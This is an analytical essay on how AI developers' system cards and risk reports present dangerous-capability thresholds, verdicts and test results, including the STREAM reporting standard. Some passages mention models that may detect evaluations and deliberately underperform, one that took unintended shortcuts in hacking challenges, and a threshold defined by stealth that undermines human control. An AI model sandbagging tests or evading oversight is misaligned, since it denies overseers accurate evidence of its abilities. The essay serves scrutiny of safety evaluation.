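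The old Grok 4 card shows that a very short document can present safeguards well. xAI divided its tests into three groups and described the measures it took right after each group's results. On page 6, for example, it reported that Grok 4 scored 60% to 71% on a set of virology questions where human experts scored 22%, and a few lines later it described the filters it had added against bioweapons. None of the longer reports in the table puts scores and safeguards so close together. But xAI didn't compare the results with any capability threshold, so a reader could find them within a minute but couldn't tell whether the model had crossed one.

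### Update cards and the cost of cross-references

Developers now release new versions every few weeks, and they often write the safety document for a new version as an update to an older one. GPT-5.2 is a simple case. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, the introduction tells readers that the approach to safeguards is "largely the same" as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Someone who wants to know what protects GPT-5.2 against misuse therefore needs:

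1. the GPT-5.2 card, for the new results and any changes
2. the GPT-5.1 document from November, which is itself an addendum to the GPT-5 card
3. the GPT-5 card from August, for the original description
4. the Preparedness Framework, for what a threshold such as High means

That makes four documents, three of them published within about four months. Readers can easily open them all, but the word "largely" implies that something changed, and unless OpenAI lists the differences, readers have to find them by comparing the cards. Even then, they can't be sure whether OpenAI dropped a safeguard that was described in August and left out in December, or saw no need to mention it again.

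Developers can also publish several documents about a single model. OpenAI published one card for GPT-5.6 when it previewed the model to a small group of partners, and another on 9 July that repeated the verdicts word for word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* then added results for a revised version, including the company's first set of tests for users under 18, and linked back to the main card.

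GPT-6 Astra came with a full card and a short *Safety Overview* on a separate page. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted before the release, sets out the two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. Short pages like these are good for most readers, as long as each one links to the full card.

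Anthropic's cards also depend on one another. In July 2026 Anthropic supported its alignment verdict on Claude Opus 5 by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had judged to be very low. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. The argument is reasonable, but checking it means consulting the Fable 5 card, which is 319 pages long. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its rating of Fable 5's alignment risk from very low to low. A reader who followed the reference to the Fable 5 card in September would still have found the old rating.

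The risk reports create a similar problem with dates. Anthropic rates the remaining biological risk from Mythos 5.1 as low, but gives its reasons in the August report, which covers models and actions only up to 15 July. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so those reasons were written about earlier models. They may well still apply, since Anthropic used similar safeguards and found only modest gains in ability. But readers have to combine the general argument in the August report with a list of changes in another document, and Anthropic refers them to earlier system cards for details of how some of the biology tests work.

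Google and Meta also rely on other documents for some details. Google DeepMind (2026) sends readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for the known limitations of Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* opens with the verdict that the new version "retains the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark". Meta presumably means the same risk levels, but only the Muse Spark report explains what those were. This falls short of Meta's promise, when it introduced these reports, to give the reasons for its deployment decisions as well as the test results.

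A decent argument for update cards is that regular readers want to know what changed, and changes are harder to spot when each card repeats the mostly identical text of the last one. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, writes that he now concentrates on what is new, and he found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the section on how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2.

But the parts that most readers need are short. Anthropic lists its biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1 in one sentence: real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, a rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. An update card could repeat a sentence like that, list the changes since the last version, and link to the section with the details. A new reader could then understand the card without opening three others.

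### Does length hide results?

The longest cards now run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's Claude 4 card, from 2025, has 124 pages by Samadi's count, and the card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 319. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six. In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues collected about 476,000 words of release documents, including 22 model and system cards, and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. That is a little over two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in the first days of that month, so keeping up could have meant a full working day spent reading four cards of average length.

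Long cards contain things that short ones leave out. The commentary *GPT-5.6* calls OpenAI's card a light read and notes that it lacks a lot of what Anthropic's cards include. For the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate how much the model helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Anthropic printed all three views, and a one-line summary would have lost the disagreement. The card also has sections on the blind spots of Anthropic's behaviour tests and on how far to trust its alignment assessment. A company that had to halve its card would probably cut passages like these before the benchmark scores.

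Complaints about length may also backfire, because a developer that wants to disclose less could cite them as a reason to go back to six-page reports. Outsiders spent much of 2025 asking for more detail, and several companies now provide it. Discouraging them seems unwise when the law requires only summaries.

Still, length causes problems even for experts. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentator who reads these cards as a regular job writes that at 319 pages you have to say "okay sure" and skip various things. A policymaker with only an afternoon will skip far more. Samadi, who wants more evidence in public, agrees that "length can create its own opacity".

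Long cards are also hard to proofread. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic logged corrections to it. Figures in three sections had used the name Mythos instead of Fable, and the card had listed the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. Neither mistake affects the card's conclusions about danger. A mistake in the summary would matter more, because most readers of a long card rely on the summary. If it gave a risk as "low" where the body said "very low", few readers would get far enough to notice.

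Anthropic deserves credit for logging these errors. But a company is more likely to contradict itself in 319 pages than in six, and readers are less likely to notice. It could guard against this by checking every verdict in the summary against the body before release, which is a small job compared with writing the card.

A report's total page count is a poor guide to how much a reader has to read. The biosecurity researcher needs 19 of the roughly 210 pages in Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card: the first page of the summary, two pages with the biology verdicts and sixteen pages of test results. In Google's Argon report she needs about 18: the three-page summary, eleven pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and about four on the safeguards. She reads about the same amount in each, although Anthropic's card has more than twice as many pages if Google's report ends soon after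 page 92. Google's 18 pages include the tests of its safeguards, but for a full account of Anthropic's tests she also needs the risk report.

The counts also depend on what a company includes and how it divides material between documents. Ordinary abilities and model welfare take up 67 pages of the Mythos 5.1 card, and Anthropic could move them to a separate file without making any danger verdict easier to find. The Mythos 5.1 card is about a third shorter than the Fable 5 card, but the totals don't show whether Anthropic cut repetition, dropped tests or moved material elsewhere. Web cards have no pages to count. Page counts for OpenAI's PDFs need a date, because a count for "the GPT-5.6 card" from before 9 July refers to the preview card. Word counts avoid some of these problems. The online card index from Free Systems, the publication behind the September count, lists GPT-6 Astra's card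 at 28,000 words, slightly below the average for system cards, but the card's full threshold assessment didn't start until section 10.

The evidence supports complaints about arrangement much better than complaints about length. The Mythos 5.1 card is one of the longest, but its biology verdict is on page 2. The GPT-5.2 update has a very short introduction and refers the reader to two other cards. Companies could keep all the detail and add a page at the front with a table like the one for Gemini 3 Pro, plus columns for safeguards and for the page where the evidence starts. For Mythos 5.1, that table would have listed manipulation as "inconclusive", with a reference to page 79.

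## Does the report say clearly whether a threshold was crossed?

A summary table entry such as "inconclusive" helps only readers who know what it means. Developers give at least five kinds of verdict on whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and some of these verdicts leave the question open. Readers can't infer the verdict from the safeguards, because developers apply similar safeguards under several verdicts.

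### Five verdicts and their consequences

The table uses Google's rules because Google has written down what it does after each of these verdicts. Most of the rules come from its current framework, but those for "cannot rule out" and for precautions come from its reports on particular models.

| Verdict | What Google does next | What a hurried reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold not reached | Treats the risk as acceptable for release | The model can't help anyone do harm |
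| Alert threshold reached, capability threshold not reached | Studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan | The model has crossed the danger line |
| Cannot rule out that the model reached the threshold | Adds safeguards in case it has | The tests found nothing |
| Safeguards as a precaution | Adds or keeps safeguards without concluding that the model reached the threshold | The model reached the threshold |
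| Threshold reached | Releases the model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable, with a written argument called a safety case | Google will hold the model back |

Developers often respond with a precautionary classification when the evidence "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. But a developer can also keep precautions in place for a model it has judged to be below the threshold, as Google did for biology with Gemini 3 Pro.

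In its report on that model, Google explained that it builds a safety margin into each decision to allow for gaps in its tests and threat models. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Under this rule, "not reached" should mean that Google has ruled the level out, which is a stronger claim than having found no proof. The current framework doesn't include the rule, so it is unclear whether "not reached" still means this in 2026.

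The verdict can depend on which rule the developer uses. In the invented biology trial, with 20 people in each group, a developer that looked only at the 1.5-fold increase would report that the model had not reached the 2-fold threshold. A developer that applied a safety margin would see that the confidence interval extends to 3.4 and report that it could not rule the threshold out. At the same success rates, it would need about 170 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 2. Turning on a filter is much easier than running a trial eight times as large, which is probably one reason developers don't settle whether the threshold was crossed.

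A finding that a model has reached the alert threshold but not the critical level can cover a wide range of ability. Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than its critical levels, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all fell between the two levels for cyberattacks. Deep Think and 3 Pro received the same verdict even though Deep Think solved 4 of 12 hard hacking challenges and 3 Pro solved 11.

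Passing the alert threshold is weak evidence about Google's legal duties, because Google chose the threshold itself and the EU's default test is how much computing went into training. But readers can mistake the threshold for something more official. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a web page that combines extracts from Google's card with legal analysis, connects the alert with EU duties that may apply when models "exceed defined capability thresholds".

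A developer can still release a model that has reached a threshold. In practice, reaching one mostly changes the paperwork and the safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Google's framework also allows release if the remaining risk is acceptable, and Google may consider, among other things, whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less well protected. Google says it aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level, but only if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", a condition that isn't met if Google thinks its safeguards work.

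### How Google's biology verdict changed

In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. The table in its model card has a column headed "CCL reached?", where Google wrote "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and added that it had safeguards in place. Google judged that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, and that the model gave uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys". This was a fairly clear answer for an open question, because it told readers that Google didn't know yet and what it was doing in the meantime.

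In November, on page 4 of its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that it initially "could not rule out" that Deep Think had reached the critical capability level (CCL), but that subsequent analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met". It added that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold under the updated framework. "Confirmed" is an odd word because it suggests that Google had expected this answer, while the August card had left the question open.

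To follow the verdict from August to November, a reader needs:

1. the Deep Think card of 1 August 2025, for the open verdict and the threshold as Google then defined it
2. version 2 of the framework, from February 2025, for what followed from reaching that threshold
3. version 3, from 22 September 2025, for the new definition
4. the Gemini 3 Pro report from November 2025, for the later verdict
5. the subsequent analysis of Deep Think

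The last item matters most and is the hardest to find. Google's sentence about the analysis includes no date, method, score or link. Google may have published the analysis elsewhere, but a reader starting from page 4 can't tell where to look.

It is also unclear which threshold Google used in the analysis. Both documents call it "CBRN Uplift Level 1", but the definition changed between them. Under the August definition, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, leading to a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Under the November definition, it reached the threshold if it gave "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that resulted in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

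Suppose, using invented numbers, one person a year attempts an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. A fivefold rise is easily a "substantial increase in ability". The additional expected harm is 0.4% of 10,000, or 40 deaths a year. Whether 40 deaths count as "severe scale" depends on a number that Google's framework doesn't give. So the same model could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

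The new definition isn't necessarily weaker, since it covers better-resourced attackers. Google calls the updated framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There's a good argument for that, because a model that helps with one step of an attack may add little danger if the other steps remain very hard. Google had already noted in the Deep Think card that an attacker would need specialised skills as well as restricted tools and materials.

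But if Google cleared Deep Think under the new definition, the change in definition may partly explain why. The same doubt applies to the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Google reported that this model did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA and about as well on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and Gemini 3 Pro had not. The new threshold may explain most of the difference, or Google may have had better evidence by November, including early results from an outside group's laboratory trial with novices, which used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

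Google could have said in one sentence whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert threshold under version 2. Companies that change their accounting rules often do something similar, restating the previous year's figures so that investors can compare the two years. The uncertainty probably did little harm, because Google kept its safeguards on.

### A clearer verdict in the same report

Google's cybersecurity verdict on Gemini 3 Pro is much easier to understand. In one row of the table on page 5, Google reports that the model solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges and 0 of 13 newer ones, and that it met the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level.

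The older challenges test single steps, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw, while the newer ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to get through several stages in a row. The model could do almost all the hard steps but couldn't complete an attack from start to finish, so a reader can see roughly why Google put it between the two thresholds.

Google also explained why the 11 successes include two in which the model found an unintended shortcut. Its experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have succeeded in the intended way, and counted both to be cautious.

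The verdict still has weak points. The results on the newer challenges were preliminary. A model scores 0 whether it fails at the first stage or the last. And Google didn't say how many of the 13 a model would have to solve to reach the critical level, so readers can't tell how far Gemini 3 Pro was from it.

"CCL not reached" also doesn't have the same consequences in every row of the table. For most risks, it means the model passes Google's test for acceptable risk. For misalignment, Google called its approach exploratory and had set no explicit rule for what risk it would accept, so even a verdict of "reached" would have had no fixed consequence for the release.

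### Gemini 4 Argon and the tracked levels

Google redefined its thresholds again in April 2026, with version 3.1 of the framework. The main addition was the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a second type of threshold below the critical level. When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses the remaining risk but doesn't have to write a safety case.

A tracked level describes a danger that is real but smaller than the one at a critical level. For biology, Google defines the tracked level by the risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Alert thresholds are easy to confuse with tracked levels because they also come before a critical level, but they only give warning of it.

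*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the new levels because they make Google deal with risks earlier. But its author objects that the tracked and critical levels for biology differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how they differ in practice. The author also notes that this was the only version of the framework Google published without a press release. Someone who knew the thresholds from the Gemini 3 Pro report could easily have missed the change.

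Between 2025 and 2026, Google moved one threshold down a class, from critical to tracked. In November 2025, it had a critical level for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In version 3.1, nearly the same sentence defines a tracked level. This looks like a relaxation, but Google's duties arguably grew, because it previously had no explicit rule for accepting this risk and now has to assess the remaining risk periodically.

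The wording of this threshold also makes verdicts awkward, because the definition already contains "cannot rule out". In principle, Google could conclude that it cannot rule out that it cannot rule out the danger. The commentary calls the definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would decide whether a model had reached the level.

Google therefore had more questions to answer in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon than it did for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 has five critical levels and two tracked ones. For biology, Google assesses Argon against the critical level from page 23 and the tracked level from page 28. It also uses both levels for loss of control, but only the critical level for cybersecurity and manipulation. A policymaker who reads "no critical level reached" in a summary should still look for the tracked levels, because the report may also have found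 significant risk.

Google puts its main findings on AI research in the headings of the Argon report, which is a good idea because even someone who only skims the table of contents will see them. One finding is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The other is that AI is automating some components of the work "but humans remain involved". Both fit a verdict of "not reached" on Google's two critical levels for AI research, which concern substantially faster progress and the full automation of a research team's work. But their wording differs from the thresholds', and they come from an overall assessment separate from the one against the critical levels. The headings would be clearer if each named the threshold and the verdict.

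Google also added a section on whether Argon detected that it was taking biology tests and deliberately did badly. This affects how far readers can trust any "not reached" verdict on a recent model, because a low score is reassuring only if the model did not underperform on purpose.

Google's decision to restrict access to Argon doesn't show that the model had crossed a threshold, though readers may have assumed so before any of this was public. Digital Journal's headline on the day of the limited release was "Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns". Under Google's framework, the company can even release a model to a few trusted testers without the full assessment, if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had crossed the threshold.

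### Precautions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had faced the same problem as Google a few months earlier. At the time, its framework sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter measures at each higher level. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that called for level 3. It released the model with level 3 safeguards without having determined whether they were required. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that these safeguards met the company's standard.

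OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, but wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold.

These decisions were sensible, because waiting for proof before adding safeguards would expose the public to possible harm in the meantime. But once the safeguards are in place, the developer has little reason to finish investigating whether the threshold was crossed, as Anthropic more or less acknowledged in the Mythos 5.1 card. Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic was still hedging its conclusion about known biological weapons.

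OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In July 2026 it treated GPT-5.6 as High for biology. By November it had "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold, as Mowshowitz quotes the card. The evidence may have improved between the two cards, or OpenAI may have dropped the cautious wording because the safeguards were the same either way. Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, so the new models' results don't obviously explain the change.

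The cybersecurity verdict on GPT-6 Astra is a better example of a public revision. OpenAI first announced that the model might reach the Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, it linked to that assessment, said it had since gathered more evidence and run more tests, and wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Readers could see what had changed and why. Google explained much less when it cleared Deep Think, although a change towards "safe" arguably needs more explanation, because outsiders will wonder whether the company wanted that answer.

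Once a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold to every new flagship model, readers learn little about any one model from that threshold. It is more useful to know how close the model is to the next threshold up. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) helps by having separate sections on the tests for High and for Critical biological capability. But in the two paragraphs that give the verdicts, OpenAI says only that the models meet High, and leaves readers to infer that they fall short of Critical. Readers can't take that for granted. Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label for biology, but writes that he isn't confident, partly because the models may recognise tests and hold back.

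Readers also can't tell from the word "precautionary" whether a model crossed a threshold. Google has used it when it didn't yet know whether the model had reached the critical level (Deep Think), when the model was below the alert threshold (Gemini 3 Pro in biology), and when the model was above it (Gemini 3 Pro in cybersecurity). Developers could avoid this confusion by stating what they found in one sentence and what they did in another. For Deep Think, Google could write "We do not yet know whether the model has reached the critical level" and "We have applied the safeguards for that level anyway".

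### "Significant" and overall judgement

Even a plain "not reached" depends on how the developer defines the threshold, and many definitions rest on adjectives. "Significant" causes particular trouble because Google uses it in at least four ways:

- On page 5 of the Gemini 3 Pro report, the model generally fails to "significantly enhance" what attackers can do with biological and similar weapons. Here the word means "by a lot".
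- Two rows further down, the model shows "no significant uplift" in manipulation over earlier models. This refers to a statistical test, which a model can pass because the effect is small or because too few people took part.
- On page 8, outside testers rate the model's potential for nuclear and radiological misuse as "moderate". On their scale, "significant" is the next step up, just below "catastrophic".
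- In version 3.1 of the framework, "significant" harm is harm that falls short of "severe".

Specialists can usually work out the meaning from the context, but someone writing a briefing may copy "no significant uplift" without that context. Google could replace "significant" with a number in the manipulation row and a description in the other rows.

Vaguely defined thresholds leave more of the decision to judgement. For biology, Google describes its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro as a "holistic, expert-led decision". The model had improved on some biology questions, and its answers about nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable. But those answers contained little that wasn't already on the web, and the experts who tried to extract dangerous help found that the model mainly saved time. Google concluded that the model fell short of the critical level. It didn't say how much weight it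 gave each finding, or what result would have changed its verdict.

Developers reasonably reply that a fixed score would often be less accurate. Google points out that multiple-choice tests cover knowledge that an attacker needs, but that this knowledge isn't enough for an attack. It calls such tests "highly uncertain proxies" for real harm, especially where practical laboratory skill matters. In its framework, it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

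The cybersecurity results support Google's case against fixing the critical level in advance. If Google had set it at solving 10 of the 12 older challenges, Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed it even though it could not complete any of the 13 realistic attacks. A rigid rule would also have forced Anthropic to keep relying on the DNA-screening test it had lost confidence in.

But judgement without a stated rule also allows a developer to introduce a harder test whenever a model passes the old one, and to report "not reached" every time. Google says it started building the newer challenges because it expected models to outgrow the older ones, as a careful developer would. Outsiders would see the same sequence if a developer were changing tests to avoid reporting that a threshold had been crossed. A safety margin doesn't resolve this doubt unless readers know roughly how large it is.

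Developers could commit in advance to how they will interpret a test result and still leave room for judgement, as Anthropic partly does with the marks it sets for some tests. Before testing its next model, Google could say that solving, for example, 3 of the 13 newer challenges would change the default verdict to "cannot rule out". Its experts could still overrule that verdict if they published their reasons.

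## Can a reader check the verdict against the test results?

Published reasons for a verdict help an outsider only if the developer also describes the tests behind them. If the biosecurity researcher reads only that a new model answered 70% of 50 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, and that the developer judges it below the threshold, she can't tell whether to worry.

If a model scores 70% on 50 questions and specialists with PhDs score 40%, the model beats the people whose advice an attacker would most want, so its score is a warning. The same score would be decent evidence that the model lacks the skill if biology students with a search engine scored 90%. The margin of error on 50 questions is about 13 percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. But if the specialists scored 65%, the model could easily be better or worse than they are.

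### What one test result depends on

She also needs to know which part of an attack the test stands in for. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat a biological attack as a chain of stages. The chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises the chance of good planning from 40% to 80%, while the chance of doing the laboratory work stays at 5% and the chance of delivery at 10%. The overall chance doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, but a planning test would show only the rise from 40% to 80%, not the two stages that keep the overall chance low. Anterola and colleagues note that most current tests cover the information stages, and that the field has no agreed AI tests for some of the later ones. They also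 warn that simply multiplying the stage probabilities understates the risk when an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage.

A sample question would show a reader whether the test requires recalling facts or solving a problem. When answers are longer than a multiple-choice letter, the grading method also matters, because graders can disagree and automated graders tend to give higher scores to answers from their own family of models.

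Elicitation can change a score more than any of these. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, gives several examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Other researchers raised a model's score on a set of Meta's cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100% by testing it better. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, since outsiders can rarely see enough to do a systematic comparison.

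The number of attempts matters most for hard tasks. In the cybersecurity tests for Gemini 3 Pro, Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has about a 5% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 200. Counting any success is a sensible way to look for danger, but readers need the number of attempts for each model to compare them.

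Finally, the reader has to know which version of the model the developer tested and whether its safeguards were on. Tests of a version without safeguards show roughly what someone could get by bypassing them, provided that removing them did not also damage the model. On two biology and chemistry tests, an OpenAI model scored better with its safety training than without it.

### The STREAM standard

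*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns needs like these into a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. The authors' organisations include GovAI, METR, Stanford and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models. The three lead authors each drafted a version from an earlier checklist. They then merged the drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

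The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test concerns, and the scores that would rule the dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, answer format, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Version tested, active safeguards, prompts, tools and time limits |
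| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, margin of error and number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, what they scored and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results |

A developer gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest. For the margin of error, for example, a labelled confidence interval earns half a point, and also giving the number of runs and printing the figures legibly earns the full point. Scorers apply the first five groups of criteria to each test separately and can apply the last group once to the whole report.

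McCaslin and colleagues think that a report doesn't allow independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion that applies. The information also has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's designers published expert scores in their own paper but the developer didn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule is strict, but it spares readers another search through cross-references.

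A developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. This seems like a good compromise, although the reader then has to trust the independent body.

STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. A company could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test, and a low score doesn't mean a model is dangerous. This version also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming, in which people probe a model for harmful help. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons rested mostly on expert sessions of this kind, so even a perfect STREAM score would have covered little of the evidence behind it.

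### What three reports from spring 2025 left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to compare. All three reports came out before STREAM, and the models are now long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of how the companies report today.

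Two of the three researchers scored most tests independently. All three then discussed the disagreements, settling a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Because they lacked time, only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report.

The total was 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. At least one company partly met 16 of the 23 for at least one test, and fully met eight of those. No company met the other seven for any test.

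Individual tests met far fewer criteria than this combined best. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The gap between the combined best and the individual scores is the most useful finding, because a company can hardly call a detail too dangerous to publish if a competitor has published the same kind of detail about a similar test.

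For example, all three companies used the same virology benchmark, but none reported both the human baseline and the confidence intervals for its scores, which a reader needed to check the verdict. Google left out the baseline, and OpenAI and Anthropic left out the intervals.

Reed and colleagues also worked through three cases:

- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of other Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. On the virology test the experts had faced a harder format than the model, so that comparison flatters the model.
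- OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. When the benchmark's designers later had both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.
- Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons and published no example. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or making plans.

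The first two gaps would have taken little work to fill. Google could have copied most of the expert scores from other researchers' papers, and OpenAI could have added a sentence saying that the easier format might hide improvement. OpenAI had explained the format of another test well, saying that it had changed multiple-choice questions into open ones.

No company met seven of the criteria, and three of those stand out: giving a sample question, giving full details of elicitation, and stating which results would have changed the conclusion. The researchers suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. For elicitation, they suggest publishing what is safe and letting an outside body check the rest. They also want developers to describe in advance a set of results that would point to a higher risk, without having to treat it as binding.

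The study is small, covering three reports, one area of risk and one kind of test. It depends on the judgement of scorers who had helped write the standard, and they think reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. They also think reporting has become more detailed over time.

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of a later report, so it is hard to say how much more detailed the later reports are. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) is a looser check. It lists which details of its danger tests each company reports, including tests for cybersecurity, which STREAM doesn't cover. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, has a similar aim to STREAM's but is meant for evaluators in general. Neither gives a count of what the 2026 reports contain.

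### Why should a score show that a model is safe?

A developer can report every detail of a test without explaining how the result supports the verdict. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly published their results and then declared their models safe enough, without giving the reasoning in between.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported results from four biology tests for o3. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or clearly beat the experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability, or at least did not rule one out. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", but it published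 scores on only six multiple-choice tests and did not say what would change its conclusion.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges without using the internet. OpenAI said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at such challenges, but it didn't say what score would count as sufficient.

None of this shows that the verdicts were wrong. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's model really did lack dangerous cybersecurity abilities, although the tests behind that claim were no good. Google and OpenAI may have had convincing evidence that they kept private, but a reader who has only the report can't count it in their favor.

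Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies. They note that OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use and that Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. Still, a developer that can explain why it judged the risk low should usually be able to describe results that would have worried it.

Anthropic's policy, by contrast, has become less specific. According to Anterola and colleagues, earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy specified which evaluations would show that a model had passed a biological threshold. Version 3.2, from April 2026, leaves that to each system card. The marks Anthropic published for some of the Mythos 5.1 tests partly make up for this, but they apply to individual tests, not to the overall verdict.

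In the same paper, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that outsiders could apply. It would require extra cybersecurity safeguards if a model completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at least once, using no more than 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have needed the extra safeguards. The test will soon be too easy to distinguish leading models from one another, but anyone with access to the simulation and a model can check whether that model passes it.

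### What a published rule lets readers find

Amazon researchers set a rule in advance for a large uplift study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 527 participants with little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, on paper only. Some had only public tools such as a search engine, some had the AI model from the start, and some planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded them on accuracy, completeness and estimated chance of success.

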